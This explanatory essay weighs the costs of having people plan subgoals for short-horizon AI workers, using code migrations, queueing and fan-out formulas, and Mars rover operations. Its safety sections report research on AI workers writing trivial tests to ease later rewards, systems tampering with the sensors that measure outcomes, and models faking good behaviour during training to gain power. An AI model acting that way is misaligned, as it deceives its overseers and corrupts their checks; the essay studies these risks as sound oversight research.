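# The costs of keeping humans as planners for short-horizon AI workers

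## What it means for people to set the subgoals and AI to carry them out

In human planning with AI workers, a person divides a large task into bounded pieces and an AI system carries out each one. The person decides the order of the pieces and what counts as finished. The AI system does its assigned piece, reports, and stops until it receives another. Some AI safety researchers favour this approach because it leaves no AI system with a long-term plan of its own to pursue. The drawback is that relying on a person to plan can slow the work, since AI systems are much faster than people at many tasks and can often plan for themselves.

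One example is a software migration, in which programmers move existing code to a new language, library or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. Suppose a company wants to replace an outdated date library with a newer one throughout a program of several hundred files. An engineer, the *human planner*, writes down five *subgoals*: find every place that uses the old library; write tests that record how the program behaves at those places today; convert three files as a trial; convert the rest in batches; remove the old library and release the result. She gives only the first subgoal to the *AI worker*, which searches the code and returns a list. She notices that the list leaves out a folder of scripts and sends the worker back. She accepts the second list and assigns the tests.

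Each return to the engineer is a *checkpoint*, where work stops until a person has reviewed it or chosen what comes next. The *turnaround time* runs from when the worker finishes one subgoal to when it receives the next, so it includes the two hours the engineer spends in a meeting as well as the ten minutes she spends reading and writing. *Subgoal size* is the amount of work between two human decisions, measured in the worker's time or in the time a skilled person would need. Those two times can differ greatly, and the ratio between them is the *speed gap*. The number of workers the engineer can keep usefully busy at once is her *fan-out*. She is using a *copilot-style workflow* if she decides after every short step, and a *delegated workflow* if she hands over the whole migration and looks mainly at the result.

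Google has run code migrations in roughly this way. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, report on three developers who carried out 39 migrations in twelve months. The developers submitted 595 code changes, 74% of them generated by a large language model, and estimated that they spent half as much time as on earlier manual migrations. In the process described in another Google paper, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), the model writes the edits, while people review the code as they would any other and add missing tests. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on developing software from written specifications, describes a similar division, in which the model speeds up the mechanical editing and people supply the purpose, the priorities and the judgement about how the changes fit the rest of the system.

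Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a larger and looser case. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. He himself decided to convert everything at once, and to translate the code mechanically and tidy it up later. He also set the stages, which began with a guide to matching the two languages and a trial on three files, then went on to all 1,448 files, the compiler errors and finally the tests. Within each stage, copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code and other copies reviewed it, with about 64 running at once at the peak. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the workers' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. When workers began interfering with one another's changes two minutes into the full conversion, he had Claude forbid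 the commands responsible. He merged the new code after 11 days. His subgoals were very large, and he left most of the line-by-line checking to AI reviewers and existing tests.

### Four roles for the person

Sumner's case shows that "a human in charge" can mean several things. Four roles are worth distinguishing because they differ in who chooses the subgoals and when a person first looks. In three of them, an *AI planner* chooses the subgoals, either for itself or for other AI systems.

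| The person's role | Who chooses the subgoals | In the date-library migration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals | The person | The engineer writes the five subgoals and assigns them one at a time |
| Approving an AI's plan | The AI, with the person's consent | The AI drafts the five subgoals, and the engineer amends or accepts them before work begins |
| Checking results | The AI | The engineer first looks when converted code is ready, and accepts or rejects it |
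| Stating the final goal | The AI | The engineer asks for the new library and uses what comes back |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar scale with five roles for the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator is the human planner, who keeps the long-term planning even when the AI could have produced a plan. The collaborator and the consultant both respond to a plan the AI drafted, but only the collaborator can edit it directly. The approver has a weaker role than the name suggests, because the AI displays its plan without asking for comments and turns to the person only for things like a password or consent to a consequential action. The observer has an activity log and an off-switch.

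Feng and colleagues take a single request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five positions while keeping the model and its tools the same. They argue that developers choose how much autonomy a system has and need not grant more whenever the model improves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise separates a model's competence from the authority people delegate to it and from how long its objectives persist. The engineer can therefore use a very capable model as the worker in her migration without letting it plan.

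The boundary of the planner's role is less clear than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues leave open where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins. A worker that must convert forty files still decides which to open first and what to do about an odd case in the thirtieth, so it always does some planning, and it does more as the subgoal grows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026) puts people's share of the first kind at about 70% and Claude's share of the second at about 80%. So human planning is common in practice, but it is mixed with planning by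 the AI.

A person who sets the subgoals can slide into another role without any change in the software. Halfway through a migration, for example, an engineer asks the AI worker what it would do next and likes the answer. A week later she is asking every time and reading the answers quickly. She still issues each subgoal, but she is now approving the AI's plan. Something similar happens with smaller permissions. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let it run instead of approving each action, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. The same users interrupt more often when something looks wrong, which suggests that they have moved from giving permission to supervising, and haven't simply stopped paying attention.

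### Why this might be safer

The safety case has two parts, one about what training rewards and one about what people understand.

Many AI systems learn partly by reinforcement learning: the system tries things, a score called the reward rates them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Write r₁ for the reward at the present step, r₂ for the reward at the next, and so on. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of

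r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *horizon* is how far ahead a system's choices are optimised. A γ near 1 makes it long. Setting γ to 0 leaves only r₁, and the result is a *short-horizon* (or myopic) worker.

In the migration, one subgoal is to write tests and a later one is to convert files so that the tests pass. If training rewards the worker for success on both, it has an incentive to write easy tests, because they make the later conversion trivial. If training rewards it only for how good the tests look to a careful reviewer when they are written, easy tests bring no later reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proved that one-step training removes this incentive and found that ordinary training produced such trivial tests. A worker can still fool the reviewer within a single step, but it is no longer rewarded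 for setting up a trick that works three steps later, which is much harder for a person to notice.

The other part of the case concerns the plan itself. Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, made an early version of this argument in April 2022 by contrasting two ways of supervising a machine. In outcome supervision, developers adjust every component according to how well the final result scores, whereas in process supervision they judge whether each step is the right thing to do, based on reasoning they can follow. Ought gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no results from very similar telescopes, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

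Ought's main working example was a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one addresses the question, is a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the papers that fail and combines the rest. If none are left, the reviewer loosens the question and searches again. A person can inspect every step without waiting to learn whether the supplements worked.

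Ought saw two advantages in this. Process supervision can be used for tasks whose outcomes come too late or never, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, provided that someone can break the long task into short ones that make sense on their own. It also gives the system no outcome measure to game. Developers who reward outcomes cannot specify everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise its score by compromising the sensors or institutions that measure the outcome than by doing the job.

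Requiring humans to do the planning is stricter than what Ought proposed. Ought allowed the system itself to split up the task so that the process could scale: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." Requiring human planners gives up that scale. In return, a person understands the plan because a person made it, and nobody has to trust an AI's explanation of why the steps belong together.

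Ought acknowledged that its process-based approach might lose to end-to-end training, which it said would almost always do better by any single measure but soon blurs what each component is for. It hoped a process-based system could prevent this blurring by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader of the forum version of Ought's argument asked why anyone maintaining such a system would build in that rule when they were under strong pressure to improve the final score. This is a good objection, and Ought's mechanism doesn't answer it. The performance penalty isn't universal, though. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that in mathematics, feedback on each reasoning step beat feedback on the final answer. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since a reader can often tell whether a line of a proof follows from the one before.

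Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic doubt in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He points out that every visible step is the result of hidden computation, so a list of steps does not reveal what went on between them. He does accept a narrower benefit. If people judge each step an AI proposes before anyone carries it out, and training uses only that judgement, then training never rewards an action for what it achieved in the world. An AI that quietly gained some influence over people or money would not learn to do so again because it had worked. Byrnes thinks this does not address the danger of an AI that has acquired long-term aims in some other way. He also expects it to make advanced systems much less capable, possibly unable to do anything significant. He bases these views on his own picture of how future AI will learn, and allows that they might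 not apply to language models.

### Short training and short assignments

The engineer's worker and the worker in the equation have short steps in different senses. A *short training horizon* means that training rewarded the model only for the present step. A *short assignment* means that a person has given the model a small piece of work, regardless of how the model was trained. The argument about rewards depends on the training horizon, but an engineer who buys access to a commercial model controls only the assignment.

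Even the training horizon is hard to establish. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, defines it as the "incentivized episode", the span after an action within which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences. That span may differ from what the developers call an episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that cares only about today should take the point. One common training method does teach agents to do this. But under some settings, another method, Q-learning, produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored the rewards of later days.

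Training a model on short tasks doesn't guarantee that it will have only short-term goals either. A system rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn the goal of maximizing its coins over those ten minutes or over all future time, and both goals might earn the same reward. Carlsmith suspects that longer training episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, though he calls part of that intuition hazy.

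Developers are meanwhile training models on longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) trains a model on tasks that can take more than 12 hours by raising the time limit in stages. *Tev* (2026) offers 1,170 training environments for agents meant to work alone for hours or days. Such training can also affect how a model does other tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 long tasks, none of them in software engineering, and it still improved at software engineering. It formed local goals more carefully and held on to the larger goal while repairing a local problem. These habits are useful, but they also mean that a model assigned to "convert these forty files" may use ways of working it learned on much longer jobs. The argument about rewards no longer holds for such a model. The engineer is protected instead by understanding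 her own plan and by the checkpoints, which limit how far a mistake or a trick can go before someone looks at the work.

A worker trained on a short horizon can still serve a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could get this person there, as long as the person can recognise a good next step, which is often easier than inventing one. But the person in this example approves subgoals rather than choosing them, so the example supports short-horizon workers more than it supports human planners. Carlsmith also cautions that people may be unable to judge the steps of the hardest tasks, and that the method may fail to compete with systems that others train directly for long-term results.

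How badly it competes depends on what it costs. Most of the costs come from the short assignment and arise however the worker learned its trade; a short training horizon can add a further loss of capability. They are of these kinds:

- Waiting: the worker stands idle while the person is asleep, busy, reading the last result or writing the next subgoal.
- Limited attention: one person can direct only so many workers before some of them start to queue.
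- Subgoal size: small subgoals multiply the interruptions, and large ones leave more of the planning to the worker and more to redo after a mistake.
- Hand-over losses: what a worker found out during one subgoal may never reach whoever does the next.
- Weak plans: good work on badly chosen subgoals still gives a poor result.
- Missed errors: people approve faulty plans and pass faulty work.
- Organisational effects: a firm that separates planning from execution changes who learns what, and who is able to correct a plan that is failing.

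## Time lost waiting for the human planner

Suppose a task has N subgoals that the worker must do one after another. Each takes the worker a time w, and each is followed by a turnaround time h before the next can begin. The total time is

T = N(w + h)

The last h is the time the person takes to accept the finished work. If the times vary between subgoals, w and h must be means, because one subgoal that sits over a weekend can add more delay than all the others combined, and a median would hide that delay.

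Take a migration like the one in the previous section, cut this time into 20 subgoals. The worker needs 30 minutes for each, and the engineer needs 10 minutes to notice that it has finished, read the result and write the next assignment. The migration takes 20 × 40 = 800 minutes, of which the worker spends 200 waiting. Now give her faster workers and leave her own pace alone:

| Worker speed | Total time | Overall gain | Share of time spent waiting |
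|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 800 minutes | – | 25% |
| 2 times faster | 500 minutes | 1.6 times | 40% |
| 10 times faster | 260 minutes | 3.1 times | 77% |
| 100 times faster | 206 minutes | 3.9 times | 97% |
| Infinitely fast | 200 minutes | 4 times | 100% |

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when only one part of it improves. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

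1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here p is w/(w + h), or 0.75, and s = 10 gives 3.1. However large s becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1 + w/h. Once the workers are ten times faster, the engineer gains more by speeding herself up. Doubling the workers' speed again would save 30 minutes, while cutting her own turnaround from 10 minutes to 5 would save 100.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition favours systems without a person in the loop, and gives the example of a trading system that has one. If the program needs a thousandth of a second to choose a trade and the person needs two seconds to read and confirm it, making the program infinitely fast would save only one part in 2,001 of the total time. The price may also have moved by the time the person confirms. The N(w + h) model counts the lost time but not the harm from a decision that is out of date when it arrives.

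Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems. If the engineer can describe ten times as much work in the same 10 minutes, the faster worker is again busy for 30 minutes at a time, and waiting falls back to a quarter of the total. So a faster AI worker doesn't by itself increase the share of time spent waiting for the planner, but it does when the planner has to keep deciding about pieces of the same size.

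### Nights and weekends

Ten minutes is a reasonable turnaround for an engineer at her desk, but if she works from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, she is there for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If an AI worker finishes at a random moment in the week, the average wait until she is next at work is about 15 hours, counting the wait as zero when she is already there.

Her absences consist of four weeknights of 16 hours and a weekend of 64, from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. The chance that the worker finishes during a gap of g hours is g/168, and the average wait from within that gap is g/2. Each gap therefore contributes g²/(2 × 168) to the mean, and working hours contribute nothing:

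(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) = 5,120 / 336 ≈ 15.2 hours

The weekend accounts for four fifths of the mean wait, because each gap in the planner's availability contributes in proportion to the square of its length. If she also checked in briefly at noon on Saturday and Sunday, the mean wait would fall to about 7 hours.

The assumption of a random moment suits long jobs with unpredictable endings, such as those where the worker stops whenever it meets a problem its instructions don't cover. It suits short subgoals less well. If the engineer starts the 20-subgoal migration at 9 on Monday and takes no breaks, she gets through 12 subgoals by 5 p.m. and assigns the thirteenth before leaving. The worker finishes that one at 5:30 and waits until morning, so the migration ends at 1:50 on Tuesday afternoon, almost 29 hours after it began. With workers that are ten times faster, it ends at 1:20 on Monday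 afternoon. That is nearly seven times faster in calendar time, well above the 3.1 in the table, because the migration no longer has to wait overnight.

Office hours can also make a small difference in worker speed have a large effect on output. Suppose each subgoal takes eight hours. If the engineer assigns one at 9:10, the worker finishes at 5:10, just after she has left, and she reads the result the next morning, so only one subgoal is completed each weekday. A worker that needs 10% less time finishes at 4:22, early enough for her to assign another that will be ready by morning, which doubles her weekday output.

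### How large the speed gap is

Output speed is the easiest part of the gap to measure. AI companies report it in tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for a small coding model on special hardware.

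An adult with ordinary speeds reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Claude Opus 5 at its standard speed writes about 2,400 words a minute, ten times as fast as this person reads and 60 times as fast as they type. The OpenAI model writes about 190 times as fast as they read and about 1,100 times as fast as they type.

These ratios affect h as well as w. In 30 minutes Claude Opus 5 can write about 71,000 words, and in 10 minutes the engineer can read 2,400, or about 3% of them. Her 10-minute turnaround is therefore possible only if she reads a summary or a sample. If she read everything, h would be ten times w, and even an infinitely fast worker would shorten the job by only about a tenth.

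The fastest models are also not the best ones. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, ranks different models at the top for output speed and for intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that OpenAI's fast model scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while its larger counterpart scored 77.3%. When a person plans the work, a faster but less accurate worker can take longer overall, because each failure adds another turnaround. If a worker takes time w per attempt and succeeds with probability q, and the person takes time h to catch each failure and send the work back or to handle a success, a subgoal takes (w + h)/q on average. With h at 10 minutes, a worker that needs 3 minutes and succeeds 77.3% of the time averages 16.8 minutes per subgoal, while one that needs no time but succeeds 58.4% of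 the time averages 17.1.

Writing speed is a poor guide to how quickly a worker finishes a whole task, since the worker also reasons, runs tests and waits for other programs. A person typing one line every ten seconds would need 37 forty-hour weeks just to retype the Bun program. Sumner's conversion took 11 days, though he had dozens of copies of Claude working at once. In Google's migrations, developers' time fell by half, a much smaller gain than the output speeds would suggest. That is about the gain Amdahl's law predicts if a model takes over half of a job and does it almost instantly.

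### Moving and waiting

People planned around delays long before they had AI workers. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied operators who controlled a mechanical hand at a distance and saw its movements late, as someone on Earth would when handling equipment on the Moon. The operators made a move, stopped until they could see its result, then made the next, rather than slowing down smoothly. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from the length of the delay, the time the task took without delay, and the number of separate moves it needed.

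Ferrell's device was rudimentary, and Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a manipulator that followed the operator's arm and hand in all six directions of movement. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a video tape through two recorders 26 inches apart. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, 360 trials in all, half of them with the delay. Nobody told the students how to cope with the delay, but all three began to move and then wait for the picture. Their completion times rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found and as N(w + h) implies.

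Black also found that the delay did the most harm when a task required precision. Carrying a block across the table took a few large, careless moves, but setting it down exactly took many small ones, each followed by a wait. If the same holds for AI workers, human planning will be slowest on work that needs frequent correction, even when the amount of work is small. Waiting also disturbed the work, because the students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds and their breathing alone was enough to move it.

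Teams that operate Mars rovers work with much longer delays. A signal can take about twenty minutes to arrive, but most of the waiting comes from the daily schedule. The team for NASA's Curiosity rover sends commands in the Martian morning, the rover carries them out, and an orbiting spacecraft relays the results to Earth. A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's day moves in and out of alignment with the team's working hours. When results arrive late in the Earth day, the planners leave them until the next morning, and the rover begins another sol before the new plan is ready.

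Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, found that 41% of Curiosity's sols were restricted in this way. On these sols, the team avoids anything that would make its latest pictures out of date, especially driving. If the rover drives during a plan that covers several sols, it can do little of the intended science afterwards, because people must see where it stopped before they can choose targets.

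The study went through three of the rover's campaigns sol by sol. The rover made substantial progress towards the campaign's goal on between 42% and 58% of the sols. It had enough spare energy and waking time for an estimated 72 more hours of work on that goal in the first campaign, which lasted 19 sols, and for 62 and 69 more hours in the other two. Difficult terrain caused some of this loss by cutting drives short and forcing the team to plan them again. But Gaines and colleagues judged that the reliance on people to inform the rover's next activities was perhaps the largest factor in its productivity, followed by the need for people to respond when something had gone wrong.

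### What the rover teams handed over

An AI has since planned part of a rover's route. The newer rover Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Claude chose. According to NASA, human planners normally set waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Claude used the same images and terrain data as human planners, and engineers tested its commands on a simulated rover before sending them.

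NASA did not report how much time this saved. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. This is a forecast made after two drives, and Anthropic supplied the model. The engineers made only minor changes to the routes. They divided one part of the path more finely because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow passage.

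Halving the planning time doesn't necessarily halve the rover's wait. If the team has until the next Martian morning to send a plan, finishing three hours early gives the planners time for other work, but the rover waits just as long. Its wait shrinks only if faster planning lets the team make a transmission it would otherwise have missed. Similarly, an AI worker in an office may wait overnight if its planner doesn't finish by 5 p.m.

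Removing a checkpoint can save the rover much more time. Perseverance used to lose track of its position on long drives, sometimes by as much as 35 metres, and stopped early to avoid possible hazards. It then sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched the picture to maps made from orbit and sent back the rover's position, which could take a day or more. NASA reports that in February 2026 the rover began doing the matching itself, in about two minutes. That is at least 700 times faster, though much of the old day must have gone on transmission and on waiting for a shift to start. The change also seems to have sacrificed little human judgement, since the software found the right position every time when the team tried it on 264 earlier stops.

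People cannot predict exactly how long an activity on Mars will take, so Curiosity's planners leave a margin after each one, and the rover often sits idle through it. Since October 2023, Perseverance has had an on-board scheduler that adjusts the timetable to how long activities really take. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the scheduler has reduced idle time significantly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

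People on Earth still choose the waypoints for Perseverance's ordinary drives, but the rover steers itself between them. It has covered more than 90% of its distance this way, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. In October 2026, after five and a half years, it passed Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres, which had taken Opportunity almost 15 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Perseverance averaged about 23 metres per sol, and Opportunity averaged 9. The rovers differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to self-driving. But the comparison suggests that a team can keep human planners and still lose much less time if the worker can do more between their decisions.

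### When the delay costs little

The share of time lost to waiting is h/(w + h), so it is small whenever something other than the person takes most of the time. Physical experiments are the clearest case. Suppose an AI worker designs a test on living cells in half an hour, the cells take two weeks to grow, and the result then waits the average 15 hours for a scientist. The scientist's absence accounts for about 4% of the cycle. A faster AI worker would also barely shorten it. A laboratory that knows when its cells will be ready can also time the start so that the result arrives during office hours.

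A delay is harmless, too, if nobody needs the result yet. If the company plans to release its migrated program on the first of the month, it loses nothing when the work ends on Tuesday the 20th instead of Monday the 19th. Within a project, a slow answer about one part does no harm while another part is further behind. In trading, by contrast, a decision can lose its value within seconds.

The loss from waiting also depends on the worker. A rover wears out even when idle, so waiting uses up part of its working life. A company that pays for a commercial model by the token pays nothing while the model waits, but it loses the benefit of having the result sooner, which may be large or close to zero.

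Some waiting improves the plan. In the first of Curiosity's three campaigns, the rover first surveyed the area and then returned to the best spots. This campaign had the lowest share of productive sols, yet Gaines and colleagues found that the team generally considered it the most satisfying. They attributed this partly to an excellent long-term plan, which helped the team use its few unrestricted sols well, and partly to the survey, which gave the scientists weeks or months to think about their findings before the rover moved on. A human planner may need weeks to think, though an AI planner might not, and all of that time is counted as loss in the N(w + h) model.

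Finally, the waiting time can be used for other work. On restricted sols, Curiosity still takes pictures and measurements from where it stands. In an office, the engineer can start a second worker on another project while she reads the first one's results. The firm gets more done in a week, but neither project finishes sooner. If the second worker's report arrives while she is still reading the first one's, one project takes longer because it has to wait for her.

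## How many AI workers one person can direct

An engineer can make up for much of this delay by running several workers at once. In the 20-subgoal migration, each subgoal took the worker 30 minutes and the engineer 10, so with one worker she was busy for only a quarter of the time. If she runs four workers on four such migrations and staggers their starts by 10 minutes, she can turn to each worker just as it finishes a subgoal. She then completes six subgoals an hour instead of one and a half. A fifth worker would not increase this rate, because four already take up all her time.

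Extra workers shorten a single migration only when some of its subgoals don't depend on one another. The engineer can have four workers convert four batches of files at the same time, but they can't safely start until the first worker has finished writing the tests.

### The fan-out formula

The formula for this limit comes from research on directing robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's *neglect time* (NT), which is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The fan-out is then

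FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

where the 1 stands for the robot the person is dealing with at the moment. If an AI worker can run for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's time, she can direct 20/5 + 1 = 5 workers. Now suppose that she also needs 3 minutes on each visit to remember what that worker was doing. The interaction takes 8 minutes, and her fan-out drops to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

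An engineer at her limit finishes one subgoal per interaction, however fast her workers are. If each interaction takes 5 minutes, she finishes 12 subgoals an hour. If the workers become ten times faster and the subgoals stay the same, neglect time falls to 2 minutes and fan-out to 1.4. She then needs fewer workers but still finishes 12 subgoals an hour.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea on people who competed for cash prizes by guiding simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the experimenters measured fan-out by counting how many were moving at a time. Fan-out averaged 1.46 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a way round the obstacles they could see. With the planning robots, it reached 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles.

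Olsen and Wood then varied the speed of the bouncing robots. When the robots moved five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Multiplying speed by the number of robots in motion suggests that the teams covered only about 1.8 times as much ground per minute.

The same trials showed that interaction time varies. It tends to grow with the number of robots because it includes deciding which robot needs attention and recalling its situation, as well as solving its problem and giving the command. As fan-out fell in the speed trials, the effort Olsen and Wood calculated for each interaction fell by more than a quarter.

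The number of workers a person can direct also depends on how much she trusts them. Olsen and Wood first measured how long each robot could run by itself, but found that people left it alone for less time than that. People stepped in before the robot reached a dead end, or gave it shorter goals because they doubted that it could manage longer ones. If an engineer checks on a worker after 10 minutes when it could run for 20, her fan-out is 3 instead of 5.

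### Workers that wait unnoticed

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each worker as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a wait time (WT) for when this doesn't happen:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A worker may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If the engineer's interactions still take 5 minutes but each worker waits an average of 3 minutes for her, she can again direct 3.5 workers.

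Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military aircraft that flew themselves but needed new plans when targets or threats changed. Unnoticed problems added an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for problems in a queue. Including both kinds of waiting reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

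One form of help, which warned people of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, seems to have backfired. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they left aircraft waiting. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The formula is also crude, because it counts the time an aircraft waits in the queue as lost attention even though the person is meanwhile helping another aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not a prediction.

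An AI worker can send an alert when it finishes, which should reduce the time it waits unnoticed. Alerts don't help when a worker has misunderstood its subgoal and is still busy, because nothing triggers one.

### Queues for one reviewer

Both formulas work with averages, but workers don't finish at even intervals. Sometimes three reports arrive together, and sometimes none arrives for half an hour. If reports arrive at random and one person reviews them, the mean wait before a review begins is

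ρ/(1 − ρ)

times the mean review time, where ρ is the reviewer's load, the share of her time that reviews take up. For reviews that take 5 minutes on average:

| Load | Reports reviewed per hour | Mean wait, in review times | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 9.6 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 11.4 | 19 | 95 minutes |

An engineer who cuts her load from 95% to 80% of capacity produces about a sixth less, but waiting falls by nearly four fifths.

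This result assumes that reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, however long the queue becomes. It also assumes that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution; if every review took exactly 5 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer is always present, takes reports in order, and works equally well at any load. The assumption about load is doubtful, because Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators also left vehicles waiting longer through inattention. Overloaded reviewers also make more errors.

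A worker that stops until its planner returns can't add to the queue while it waits, so the assumption that reports keep coming doesn't fit it. If the engineer again has five workers, and the 20 minutes of work and 5 minutes of interaction both vary at random in the same way as the review times, she completes 9.6 subgoals an hour instead of the ideal 12. Each report waits about 6 minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the table for the same load. With eight workers she completes 11.6 an hour, but the average wait rises to 16 minutes. Workers beyond her fan-out therefore add a little output but slow every project down.

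If workers go straight on to new tasks, however, nothing limits the queue. It can also grow while the reviewer is away. Programmers usually submit a code change as a *pull request*, a proposal that waits for someone to accept it and merge it into the main program. Amplifying, a site that tracks pull requests from AI coding agents, counted only 2.3% fewer per day at weekends than on weekdays between May and October 2026. If one arrives every hour, day and night, and takes 5 minutes to review, reviewing takes only 14 hours a week. But an engineer who leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday will have 64 to review at 9 a.m. on Monday, which will take more than five hours.

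### OpenAI's Symphony

A team at OpenAI reached its limit at about the number of workers in the example above. The team had decided that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would write every line of an internal tool. Each engineer opened several Codex sessions, assigned tasks, reviewed the output and corrected the agents along the way. Most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions, according to *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026). With more, they became less productive. They forgot which session was doing what, and had to keep nudging agents back on course and finding out why long tasks had stalled.

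The team responded by building Symphony, a program that assigns work from a task board, an online list where software teams record what needs doing. Symphony gives every open task its own agent and workspace, restarts agents that crash, and keeps each one going until the task is ready for review. The engineers now write tasks and look at the results instead of watching sessions, and a product manager or designer can do the same without touching the code. The results can include a video of a requested feature working.

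The agents also took over much of the planning. For a large job, an engineer files a task for an agent to study the code and propose a plan. Once the engineer is happy with the plan, the agent writes a tree of smaller tasks and marks which ones depend on others. For example, the agents began upgrading one of the team's tools only after they had finished a migration that the upgrade depended on. *Building Symphony*, a separate post by the engineer who built the system, describes a migration that an agent divided into more than 20 tasks, grouped in phases that each started when the previous one was done. Agents also file new tasks when they notice a possible improvement, and people decide later whether to schedule them.

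On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks. But Kotliarskyi and colleagues also report that engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through a task, and that some results missed the point entirely. When that happened, the team improved the tests, tools and written guidance so that the next agent would do better. *Building Symphony* describes another remedy, in which the engineer rewrites the task and tells the agent to start again without reusing its first approach. Engineers still work directly with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need expert judgement.

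Symphony also depends on well-organised code. As a stress test, its builder ran it on a simple to-do app without preparing the project for agents, and told one agent to request new features forever. The agents broke one another's work and got stuck resolving the conflicts.

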